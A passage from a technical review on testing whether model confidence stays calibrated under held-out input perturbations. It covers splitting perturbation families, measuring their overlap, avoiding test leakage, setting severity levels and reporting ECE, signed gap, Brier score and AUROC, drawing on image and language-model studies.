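The second step matters because heavier damage probably also moves an image further in feature space, so a search for distance alone might have just returned the hardest corruptions. They also settled on the procedure before checking how any augmentation method performed on the selected corruptions, so they couldn't choose ones that made a particular method look bad.

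The error rates, in percent, were:

| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Change | Gain over baseline, ImageNet-C | Gain over baseline, ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | +3.4 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
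| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | +5.1 | 9.3 | 3.8 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to patches of the training images, matches AugMix on ImageNet-C but has the highest error of the five methods on the new benchmark. AutoAugment, a learned combination of standard transforms, ranks last on ImageNet-C but third on the new benchmark. The methods that mix many different transforms generally kept more of their gains, probably because a broad mixture is more likely to contain something close to a new corruption.

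The ranking still depends on which corruptions are in the benchmark. One of the ten, "blue noise sample", is conceptually similar to impulse noise, although the distance measure placed it far away. Without it and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, about the same as the baseline's 57.4%. AugMix was still clearly better, at 54.3%. These are error rates, not calibration errors.

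Mintun and colleagues conclude that developers should split transforms the way they ordinarily split examples, fitting a model on the training set, choosing its settings on the validation set and scoring it once on the test set. Robustness experiments use very few perturbations. ImageNet-C has 15 types, and several training schemes use around ten basic transforms. Developers can easily fit a method to 15 corruptions by checking progress on them repeatedly. Mintun and colleagues therefore propose two dissimilar sets of transforms, one for validation and one for the final test, in addition to the transforms used in training. They don't consider ImageNet-C's own four validation types dissimilar enough.

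### Measuring overlap by training

A more direct way to find out whether two perturbations belong together is to train on one and test on the other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, define a model's robustness $R_c^m$ as the accuracy of model $m$ under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. They train $m_1$ with corruption $c_1$, $m_2$ with corruption $c_2$, and a standard model $s$ with neither. The overlap is

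$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{s}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested one. Identical corruptions score 1, and corruptions with no mutual benefit score 0.

The three noises in ImageNet-C overlap strongly, and so do the corruptions that damage texture, such as the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression. Laugros and colleagues also found two new corruptions that overlap with none of the benchmark's 15: a plain border around the image and a plain square placed over part of it. They then tested four published models that beat a standard network on ImageNet-C, and three did worse than that network on both new corruptions.

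The formula also works on Belinkov and Bisk's translation results, with BLEU in place of accuracy. Letter swaps and full scrambling have an overlap of 0.46, but training on scrambling gives 89% of the possible benefit on swaps, while training on swaps gives only 3% on scrambling. Testers should look at the two fractions separately, because only transfer from a training family to a test family can make a defense look better than it is. Letter swaps and keyboard typos have an overlap of 0, though both are character noise. That result comes from a small 2017 network, so it would be safer to keep swaps and typos in one family unless the model under test shows the same separation.

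In a calibration test, the natural way to measure overlap between families is to compare reductions in ECE. Suppose the undefended model has an ECE of 0.20 on scanning errors, training on scanning errors lowers it to 0.05, and training on typos lowers it to 0.08 (invented numbers). Training on typos then gives 0.12 of the 0.15 reduction from training on scanning errors, or 80%, so the two should count as one family. Comparing six families this way takes six training runs. Someone other than the builders of the defense should do them, using plain fine-tuning, because anyone who sees the results learns what helps on the test families.

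Training on one perturbation family can improve robustness to dissimilar ones. In *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Gulshad and Smeulders (2021) chose six image perturbations with as little correlation as possible and trained networks on one at a time. Training on elastic deformation generally improved robustness to the others, though not to Gaussian noise on three of the six datasets.

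### Families for text

The question about the train that leaves at 3:40 pm can illustrate the main candidates.

| Candidate | Example | Main danger to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Character noise | "the trip tkaes 85 minutes" | A digit changes, or a typo produces another real word |
| Word substitution | "the journey takes 85 minutes" | The new word changes a condition |
| Paraphrase | "If a train departs at 3:40 pm …" | A condition disappears or a new one enters |
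| Formatting | The question in capitals, with extra line breaks | Tables, code or answer options lose their structure |
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about the conductor | The added sentence turns out to be relevant |
| Recognition errors | "Win does the train arrive?" (speech) or "A train 1eaves" (scan) | A misread number or name |
| Naturally occurring errors | "A train leave at 3:40 pm and trip takes 85 minutes" | The writer's intention is unclear |
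| Adversarial edits | Whichever typo or synonym harms the model most | The search finds edits that change the answer |

These eight candidates are not eight families. "Naturally occurring" describes where an error comes from, and "adversarial" describes how someone selected it, so both can contain the same kinds of edits as the other rows. Recognition errors also have two different causes. Scanning software confuses characters that look alike, while speech software confuses words that sound alike and usually writes a correctly spelled wrong word. Sorting by mechanism gives a better basis for the split:

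| Mechanism | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Wrong characters | Character noise, scanning errors, people's typing errors, adversarial typos |
| Similar sounds | Speech-recognition errors, misspellings based on pronunciation |
| Changed wording | Word substitution, paraphrase, adversarial synonyms |
| Changed layout | Formatting |
| Added text | Irrelevant context, adversarial sentences |

If a team trains on random typos and tests on adversarial typos, it has held out a way of choosing edits. This is useful for testing against attackers, but typos are still a family the model saw in training.

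There is good evidence for separating wrong characters from changed wording. Bremerman, Ren and May (2022), in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, tested translation into English on sentences that learners of English had worded in many equivalent ways. The test set contained, for example, the same request with a common or a rare word for "please". They fine-tuned one model on different data and measured BLEU:

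| Fine-tuning data | Hungarian | Portuguese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 49.5 | 44.6 |
| The most common wording of each sentence | 52.7 | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| The most common wording and nine synthetic variants | 51.3 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| Ten wordings by people | 65.9 | 67.3 | 65.2 |

For Hungarian and Portuguese, the synthetic variants were character noise and changes of capitalization. Compared with training on the most common wording alone, training on these variants lowered the score by 1.4 points for Hungarian and raised it by 1.6 for Portuguese, while training on wordings written by people raised it by 13 to 16 points. Training on character noise does little to help a model handle rewording, at least in translation.

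For Japanese, the synthetic variants were rewordings made by simple rules, such as swapping one pronoun for another, and they didn't help either. So the way a perturbation is generated matters, as well as its family, and a test on rule-made paraphrases may poorly predict how a model handles the ways people actually rephrase things.

Generated errors can also be too mild or too harsh. *NoiseQA* (2021) altered questions with keyboard, speech-recognition and translation errors, in a synthetic and a natural version of each. Google's speech recognition had a word error rate of 31% on recordings of people but 17% on synthetic speech. For keyboard errors, the rate was lower in the natural set (7%) than in the synthetic one (24%). A good test should include some naturally occurring errors, grouped by mechanism so that errors of the same kind don't end up on both sides of the split.

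The perturbation families should not include changes to the prompt that asks for a confidence score. Such changes alter how confidence is measured, so they belong in a separate experiment. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the prompts around a question and scored how stable the model's stated confidence remained. The stability score was 0.986 when the answer prompt changed and 0.913 when the confidence prompt changed, for instance by asking for a number from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1.

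No set of perturbations covers every unfamiliar input. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* includes HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that judge two sentences by the words they share. At every model size, miscalibration on HANS's unperturbed questions was larger than the changes caused by typos and other surface edits. Holding out perturbation families tests only new versions of familiar questions, so new kinds of questions need a separate test.

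### Checking that the answer survives

The simplest way to keep a perturbation from changing the correct answer is to stop the generator from editing the text that answer depends on. The French benchmark *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* protects numbers, structural markers and, in questions about a word's meaning, that word. It also excludes listed cases in which an edit would turn one word into another, and keeps the order of the answer options fixed.

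Two language models then screen the results. Each receives the original question, the perturbed versions, a record of the edits, the options and the reference answer. It first checks that the original question and answer are sound, then checks whether each perturbed version still supports that answer. The screening models don't have to solve the question because they are given the answer, so this procedure should discard fewer fair but difficult questions than a filter that requires a correct solution. Neither screening model should be the model under test, however, because the tested model's mistakes could then determine which questions remain.

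Three annotators checked the screening by reviewing the 26 sets of versions that had failed or received an invalid judgment from one of the screening models, along with 210 sets chosen at random from the rest (5% of the whole benchmark). After this review and a check of the source questions, the team replaced four sets.

Such an audit can only rule out fault rates above a limit set by its size. If perturbation changes the correct answer to a share $q$ of the questions, and the model would otherwise be right with probability $a$, measured accuracy falls by about $qa$ and the signed gap rises by the same amount. If reviewers find no faults in 210 random cases, the true fault rate could still be up to 1.4% at 95% confidence, which could create about 0.013 of false overconfidence for a model with 90% accuracy. The French sample had only 70 cases for each type of perturbation. Even if all 70 were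 clean, the fault rate could be up to 4.2% and the false overconfidence up to 0.038, so a worst-family result needs a large enough audit of each family.

Some families need extra checks. A paraphrase can drop a condition without looking wrong, so reviewers have to compare it with the original. Testers can't stop speech and scanning software from making errors in numbers, so they have to remove the affected questions afterwards. For adversarial edits, reviewers should check the edits that the search finally selected rather than a random sample of those it tried. Changing the true answer is an easy way to make the model appear wrong, so the selected edits will change the answer much more often than the sampled ones.

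Some perturbations are meant to change the answer. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) includes entity swaps, which keep the syntax but change whether a statement is valid. These swaps are useful for testing whether a detector of false statements responds to facts, but the edited questions need their own answer key.

### A fixed split or leave-one-family-out

In a fixed split, each family keeps one role throughout, while in leave-one-family-out, every family takes a turn as the test family. The amount of work each design requires depends mainly on how the team chooses the defense's settings.

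Suppose a study uses six perturbation families: character noise, word substitution, paraphrase, formatting, irrelevant context and speech-recognition errors. The defense has one setting, such as penalty strength, with ten candidate values, each needing its own training run.

With a fixed split, the team could train on character noise, formatting and irrelevant context, tune on speech errors, and test on word substitution and paraphrase. It would train ten models, one run each, pick the one with the lowest ECE on speech errors, and score only that one on the two test families.

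Leave-one-family-out testing with six perturbation families takes six rounds, each testing on a different family. Each round could use four of the remaining families for training and the fifth for tuning. With ten runs per round, the total is 60 runs.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes a more thorough way to tune. In domain generalization, a model trains on several kinds of data, such as photos and cartoons, and must work on another, such as sketches. The method is to leave out each training domain in turn, average the results for each setting, and retrain with the best setting on all the training domains. With five families available in each round and ten settings, that takes 5 × 10 + 1 = 51 runs, or 306 over six rounds. Many of these are duplicates, because a model trained without typos and paraphrases can be used both in the round that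 tests on typos and in the round that tests on paraphrases. Six families form 15 pairs, so 15 × 10 + 6 = 156 runs are enough.

| Design | Training runs | Families with a held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | 10 | 2 |
| Leave-one-family-out, one tuning family per round | 60 | 6 |
| Leave-one-family-out, tuning on every remaining family | 156 | 6 |

*OoD-Bench* (2021) avoided the thorough procedure, partly because of the resources it required, and tuned on data that matched neither the training nor the test distribution. In one of its two tuning methods, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reserved one environment for choosing settings. A separate perturbation family for tuning serves the same purpose here.

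Ordinary leave-one-family-out has a weakness that MNIST-C's version shared: close relatives of the test family can remain in training. When word substitution is the test family, the defense may still train on paraphrases, which also change vocabulary. The following schedule avoids this by keeping the two together:

| Round | Training families | Tuning and testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Character noise, formatting, irrelevant context | Tune on speech errors, test on word substitution and paraphrase |
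| 2 | Word substitution, paraphrase, formatting, speech errors | Tune on character noise to test irrelevant context, and the reverse |
| 3 | Word substitution, paraphrase, character noise, irrelevant context | Tune on formatting to test speech errors, and the reverse |

Each round takes ten runs, so 30 runs give all six families a held-out score. Rounds 2 and 3 may select two different models from the same ten, one for each test family. Round 1 is the earlier fixed split, so a team can start with it and add the other rounds later.

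Training results also vary by chance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total across nine methods and seven datasets. Three repetitions here would raise the totals to 30 runs for the fixed split, 90 for the three-round schedule and 468 for the most thorough design.

The two designs also measure different things. A fixed split tests one particular model, which the team can then release with its scores. But two test families are a small sample, and they may happen to suit the defense. There are 60 ways to divide six families into groups of three, one and two, so the team has to choose one before seeing any results.

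Leave-one-family-out testing evaluates a training recipe. It shows which families the recipe fails on and gives a worst case over all six, which is much more informative than a worst case over two. But each score comes from a different model. If the team then trains the released model on all six families, it has no held-out score for that model. By then the developers will also have seen results on every family, and those results may influence any later changes to the recipe. A good compromise is to develop the recipe with leave-one-family-out testing, set aside a seventh family, and use that family only once, to score the final model.

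### Leakage

Leakage occurs whenever information about the test families reaches the defense. This happens most often through tuning, since a family counts as seen once a team has used it to choose settings.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much choosing settings on the test domains can raise accuracy. On a set of photos with different backgrounds, average accuracy on three test domains was 74.3% when they chose settings without the test domains and 75.5% when they chose the best setting for each one. Requiring a single setting for all three reduced the advantage from 1.3 points to 0.7. In four such comparisons, this requirement removed between 35% and 79% of the advantage. A defense should therefore use the same settings for all its test families, although this only reduces the leak of test information and doesn't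 eliminate it.

A difference of a point or so can matter because the gain from a defense can be just as small. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* recounts Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that most of the improvements on Colored MNIST, a set of digits with misleading colors, disappear when the test domain isn't used to choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label any result that involved such tuning and to limit access to the test domain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls benchmarks of this kind contradictory, since every evaluation uses the domain that is supposed to be unknown. A team can at least report how many times it evaluated on the test families.

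A defense may also use perturbations when it answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tries to recover calibration by perturbing each question six times and sampling one answer from each version. If a defense does this with paraphrases, paraphrase counts as a seen family, even though the defense involves no training.

Questions can also leak from the training set into the test set. If a model sees the train problem with typos in training and a paraphrase of it in the test, it may remember the answer and how confident it was. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz divided their handwritten digits among the domains for this reason. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* keeps each question, its variants and other questions based on the same passage in the same part of the data.

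Shared generators are harder to notice. Suppose one language model writes both the irrelevant sentences for training and the paraphrases for the test. The perturbations work differently, but both sets may have the same recurring phrases, similar sentence lengths and unusually clean punctuation. A defense could learn to lower its confidence on any text in that style. A tester can measure this effect by having a second model or a person write part of the test set. If ECE is clearly lower on the paraphrases from the shared generator, at similar accuracy, the defense has probably learned to recognize the generator.

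Pretraining is the last route by which test perturbations can reach a model, and nobody can close it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures with the same kinds of damage as ImageNet-C in LAION, a huge collection of web images. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, while their own benchmark of six highly artificial distortions was about 70 away. Modern models reach similar, high scores on ImageNet-C but differ widely on the new distortions. Part of that spread may reflect difficulty, because Li and colleagues chose demanding distortions and, unlike Mintun and colleagues, didn't match their difficulty to ImageNet-C's.

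Pretraining can even matter more than the method under study. Yu and colleagues compared training a whole pretrained network with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained part unchanged. Training only the last layer scored higher on a dataset of everyday objects (67.9% against 65.5%) but far lower on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%), which look very different from the pretraining photos. When the test resembles the pretraining data, a good score may have little to do with the training that researchers wanted to evaluate.

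Language models are pretrained on web text, which is full of typos, paraphrases and stray remarks, so hardly any realistic text perturbation is new to them. A tester could invent a new one, such as reversing every third word, but few users write that way. "Unseen" therefore has to mean unseen by the defense. The defended and undefended models should share the same pretraining, so that any difference between them comes from the defense. If ECE on held-out paraphrases is 0.12 without the defense and 0.07 with it, the defense accounts for the 0.05 reduction. The remaining 0.07 was measured on a model pretrained on millions of paraphrases, and ECE could be much higher on an input unlike anything in its training data.

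## Setting severity levels and scoring each family at each level

The tester has to choose how strongly to apply each held-out family, as well as which families to hold out. A typo generator, for example, can change one letter of a question or half its letters, and that choice can determine whether a defense passes.

### Amount of change and amount of harm

The simplest way to set severity is by the amount of change, such as the share of characters or words that a program alters. Other testers can reproduce such a level exactly, and it means the same thing for every model. Researchers can also compare it with real use by counting how many words people misspell.

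A given typo rate is much more severe when it applies to characters rather than words. The French benchmark *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* puts keyboard typos in 5% of words at its low level and 10% at its high level. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* used typos in 20% of characters. If each character has a 20% chance of changing, a five-letter word stays intact with probability $0.8^5 = 0.33$, so about two in three such words contain an error.

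The same amount of change can do more harm in one perturbation family than in another. In *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021) tested an image classifier on 15 corruption types. Its accuracy was 95.3% on clean images, 93.8% with altered brightness and 47.3% with Gaussian noise, although every type uses the same five-level scale. The harm also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a typo rate of 0.7 cut the accuracy of Qwen models on grade-school math from about 40% to about 27%, while accuracy on simpler classification tasks generally fell less.

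The alternative is to set severity by harm, measured as the accuracy that an undefended reference model loses. Here is how a tester might do it for typos (invented numbers):

| Characters altered | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reference model | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

To set a level that lowers accuracy by 0.10, the tester needs the strength at which accuracy is 0.70. That is halfway between 0.74 and 0.66, so the estimated strength is 7.5% of characters. The tester then finds the strength at which each other family also lowers accuracy by 0.10. With the families matched this way, a larger loss of accuracy in the reference model can't explain a higher ECE on one family, so the higher ECE suggests a difference in how confidence responds.

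The loss should be in absolute points. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, instead divide the lost accuracy by the clean accuracy:

$$\mathrm{RDI}(r) = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_r}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $A_r$ is accuracy at noise rate $r$. On trivia questions, noise cut the accuracy of LLaDA 8B from 0.185 to 0.128 on average, and that of Llama 3 8B from 0.545 to 0.323. The relative losses are fairly similar, at 0.32 and 0.41, but the absolute losses are 0.057 and 0.222. If an overconfident model keeps its confidence unchanged, its ECE rises by the absolute loss, so the two models would differ almost fourfold in how much calibration they stood to lose.

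Some perturbation families can't reach a given level of harm. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of small models that choose among fixed options, typos and mixed noise lowered one model's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, while removing accents caused no detectable loss. Faithful paraphrases may also fall short of a target level. The tester should then leave the paraphrase cell for that level empty, because filling it would require paraphrases that no longer preserve the answer.

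How much harm a perturbation does also depends on the reference model. When *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* put typos in 20% of the characters, 17% of the smallest model's answers changed on one dataset, compared with 5% to 8% for the larger models. Severity levels set on a small model may therefore be too mild for a large one. The best reference is the undefended version of the model under test.

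A good compromise is to choose the levels by how much they harm the undefended model's performance, and publish them as amounts of change to the input. If a report says "typos in 7.5% of characters, which lowered the undefended model's score by 10 points", readers can reproduce the level and see how hard it was. The tester should set the levels on questions that don't appear in the final test, so that chance results on the test questions can't influence them. The builders of the defense shouldn't see the results, since they come from the held-out families.

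### The same questions at every level

Every severity level should use the same questions, including a clean version of each, so that no cell looks worse only because its questions are harder. Reusing questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose typos lower accuracy from 0.80 to 0.74. If the clean and typo versions use separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of that drop, the typical size of its chance error, is about 0.027. If both use the same 500 questions, and 50 answers go from right to wrong while 20 go from wrong to right, it is about 0.017.

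The edits should also be nested, so that the heavy version keeps every edit in the light one and adds more. If typos are drawn independently for each level, they might change the one word that matters in the light version but leave it unchanged in the heavy version. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* nests its edits, and its high level always alters at least one more word than its low level. This required excluding texts with too few editable words for two levels, so very short questions are probably underrepresented.

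For each task, the benchmark uses different sets of 200 questions for missing apostrophes, missing accents and typos. Comparing each variant with its own original removes most of the difference in difficulty, but some questions may still be more sensitive to perturbation than others. Using one set for all families is safer when every perturbation can be applied to every question.

If a perturbation changes a question's correct answer at one severity level, the tester should drop that question from all levels. Otherwise the high-severity levels would keep only questions whose correct answers are hard to change, which would make high severity look milder than it is.

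### How calibration changes with severity

The standard design for measuring a severity curve comes from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained image classifiers on clean photos using several methods for estimating uncertainty, then scored each classifier on 16 types of corruption at five intensities. For each intensity, they plotted the median, quartiles and extremes of ECE over the 16 types, which shows both the trend across intensities and the spread between types.

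Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption increased. At low intensity, the methods had similarly low ECE. At higher intensities, temperature scaling fitted on clean images had significantly higher ECE, but it still did better than no recalibration. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, degraded the least.

The ranking of methods also changed with severity. On handwritten digits, one approximate Bayesian method had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but by far the best Brier score under heavy rotation or shifting. A tester who looked only at clean or lightly perturbed inputs would have rejected it.

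ECE doesn't always rise steadily. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, reported ECE at every severity of ImageNet-C, averaged over the corruption types. Two of their networks, both trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, had these results:

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, accuracy | 0.782 | 0.651 | 0.550 | 0.476 | 0.359 | 0.254 |
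| ResNet-50, ECE | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.072 | 0.098 |
| ResNet-200, accuracy | 0.808 | 0.729 | 0.653 | 0.606 | 0.520 | 0.431 |
| ResNet-200, ECE | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.052 |

The ResNet-50 was better calibrated at severity 2 than on clean photos, although it had lost 23 points of accuracy. By severity 5, its ECE had tripled. Testing only at severity 2 would have made it seem that corruption improves calibration.

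Khosla and colleagues don't give signed gaps, so the cause of the dip is uncertain. One possible cause is underconfidence on clean inputs. The language model Llama 3 8B was underconfident on the clean science questions that Yadav and colleagues used, with an accuracy of 0.840, a mean confidence of 0.768 and an ECE of 0.077. If noise lowered its accuracy by seven points without changing its mean confidence, the signed gap would almost disappear and ECE could fall sharply. Stronger noise would then make the model overconfident, and ECE would rise again.

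Recent curves for language models are flatter, mainly because the perturbations are milder. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* scored six models on original questions and on the low and high levels of its French variants:

| Model | Accuracy, original to high | ECE: original, low, high | Brier score: original, low, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.740 to 0.722 | 0.047, 0.049, 0.056 | 0.370, 0.379, 0.388 |
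| Qwen3-14B | 0.784 to 0.771 | 0.065, 0.058, 0.060 | 0.314, 0.318, 0.323 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.807 to 0.800 | 0.038, 0.042, 0.046 | 0.276, 0.283, 0.289 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.624 to 0.611 | 0.240, 0.241, 0.242 | 0.597, 0.603, 0.608 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.759 to 0.747 | 0.164, 0.162, 0.168 | 0.394, 0.399, 0.407 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.787 to 0.780 | 0.164, 0.167, 0.166 | 0.368, 0.377, 0.379 |

The Brier score gets worse at every step for every model, but ECE shows no consistent trend. (These Brier scores are larger than the ones defined earlier, apparently because they sum the errors over all answer options.) No model lost even two points of accuracy, so ECE had little room to rise. On the same benchmark, temperatures fitted on the original questions still worked well on the variants. This agrees with Ovadia and colleagues' results at low intensity, but it does not show what would happen under heavier noise.

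Even a small loss of accuracy can matter to software that acts on confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* chose confidence thresholds on clean text so that at least 95% of accepted answers would be correct, then applied the same thresholds to noisy text. Accuracy fell by only a few points, but the new errors were among the accepted answers, so fewer than 95% of those answers were correct.

A perturbation can disrupt a shortcut that a model relies on. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* found that heavy typos on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on shared words, raised ECE by 0.069 in one question format and lowered it by 0.014 in another. The researchers attribute the decrease to typos breaking the exact word matches that the model relied on, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.07 to 0.08, so there may have been no decrease.

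### Four scores for each cell

A single number can't describe how confidence behaves in a cell. The tester should compute four, along with accuracy and mean confidence:

| Score | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | The average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy | The direction of the gap, and whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones |
| Signed confidence gap | Overconfidence or underconfidence on average | Errors in different bins that cancel out |
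| Brier score | The squared error of confidence, which reflects both calibration and separation | Which of the two has changed |
| AUROC | How well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones | Whether the confidence values are too high or too low |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the ranking score from the experiments on noisy math problems. With $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$ for the confidence of a random right and a random wrong answer, and ties counted as half,

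$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

The 100 answers from the first ECE example show why ECE needs the other scores. Assume that all the answers in a bin have exactly the same confidence, and compare that model with one that gives the same answers but always reports 0.61, the overall accuracy:

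| Confidence | ECE | Signed gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.60 or 0.90 | 0.12 | +0.08 | 0.229 | 0.67 |
| Always 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0.238 | 0.50 |

The constant has a perfect ECE but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The first model does help, since 60% of its answers at confidence 0.30 are wrong, compared with 24% of those at 0.90.

Ovadia and colleagues explain how the Brier score can detect this difference. It splits into a calibration term, a separation term and a term for how uncertain the outcomes are. With $a$ for overall accuracy, and equal confidence within each bin,

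$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)^2 - \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - a\big)^2 + a(1-a).$$

For the first model this gives 0.015 − 0.024 + 0.238 = 0.229, and for the constant it gives 0 − 0 + 0.238 = 0.238. The first model has the better, lower Brier score because its separation reduces the score by more than its calibration error increases it.

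The last term makes the Brier score hard to compare across severities. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60, $a(1-a)$ rises from 0.16 to 0.24 even if the model stays perfectly calibrated. The rising Brier scores in the French benchmark may therefore come partly or wholly from lower accuracy. Below an accuracy of 0.50 the term shrinks, so a calibrated model's Brier score can improve as the model gets more answers wrong.

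AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE. A model that gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 has an AUROC of 1, however many answers are wrong. AUROC is also unreliable when a cell has very few right or very few wrong answers, and it is undefined if either kind is missing.

These conflicts occur in practice. *Calibration Is Not Enough* compared ten ways of estimating confidence for 11 language models. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, four of them had these average scores:

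| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the model's attention patterns | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Adjusted token probabilities ("boosted") | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states (SAPLMA) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The attention score has by far the lowest ECE of the four but is the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. The boosted probabilities rank answers well but are far too high or too low. Recalibration could probably fix the boosted probabilities, but no simple rescaling could improve the attention score's ranking.

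The signed gap matters because ECE can stay the same while a model switches from overconfidence to underconfidence. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to choose among fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. They then replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones:

| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE |
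|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.869 | 0.935 | +0.066 | 0.070 |
| 10% | 0.867 | 0.821 | −0.046 | 0.064 |
| 20% | 0.835 | 0.712 | −0.123 | 0.131 |
| 40% | 0.781 | 0.538 | −0.243 | 0.244 |

With 10% wrong labels, accuracy and ECE hardly changed, but mean confidence fell by 11 points and the model became underconfident. The two models need opposite corrections, because the first model would lead software to accept too many wrong answers, while the second would lead it to send too many right ones for review.

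This experiment tested label noise and left the test questions unaltered. Khan and Misri ran each noise level only once. The training procedure also fitted its temperatures on partly wrong labels, which may explain some of the underconfidence. But the same arithmetic applies to perturbed inputs, where a defense could change a gap of +0.07 to −0.06 and appear to have had no effect.

### Stable confidence and calibrated confidence

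For calibration, confidence should stay the same when the input changes only if accuracy does too, although people sometimes call any unchanged confidence robust. If a calibrated model's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60, its mean confidence should also fall by 0.20. A model whose mean confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.70 for the same drop in accuracy has also responded by the right amount, but it is overconfident by 0.10 both before and after.

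The tester can therefore compare the confidence a model loses with the accuracy it loses. Khosla and colleagues' table puts bounds on the ResNet-50's mean confidence, because ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Mean confidence was at least 0.782 − 0.039 = 0.743 on clean photos and at most 0.254 + 0.098 = 0.352 at severity 5. It therefore fell by at least 0.39, about three quarters of the 0.53 drop in accuracy.

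Confidence can also barely change as noise increases. Yadav and colleagues tested two diffusion language models and two left-to-right models under 32 noise conditions. At a noise rate of 30%, the diffusion models' mean confidence was still at least 0.93 although their accuracy had fallen sharply, which fits the almost constant confidence that *Unsure but Certain* found in LLaDA. The left-to-right models' confidence fell along with accuracy, but this didn't make them calibrated, since Llama 3 8B already had a confidence of 0.821 and an accuracy of 0.460 on clean math problems. Yadav and colleagues also applied the noise to the instructions and answer options, so some of these changes may not come from noise in the questions themselves.

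Tian and colleagues propose a mechanism for such unresponsive confidence in image classifiers. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, or vector, $\mathbf{x}$, and compares it with a vector $\mathbf{w}_y$ for each category $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\|\mathbf{w}_y\|\,\|\mathbf{x}\|\cos\phi_y\big).$$

The angle $\phi_y$ between the vectors mostly determines which category the network predicts, while the length $\|\mathbf{x}\|$ determines how confident it is. Training on clean images rewards long vectors because they push the probability of correct answers towards 1. When Tian and colleagues added Gaussian noise, the angles changed but the lengths stayed close to those of clean images. The network therefore made more mistakes without a matching drop in confidence. This evidence is correlational and comes from image networks, so language models may work differently.

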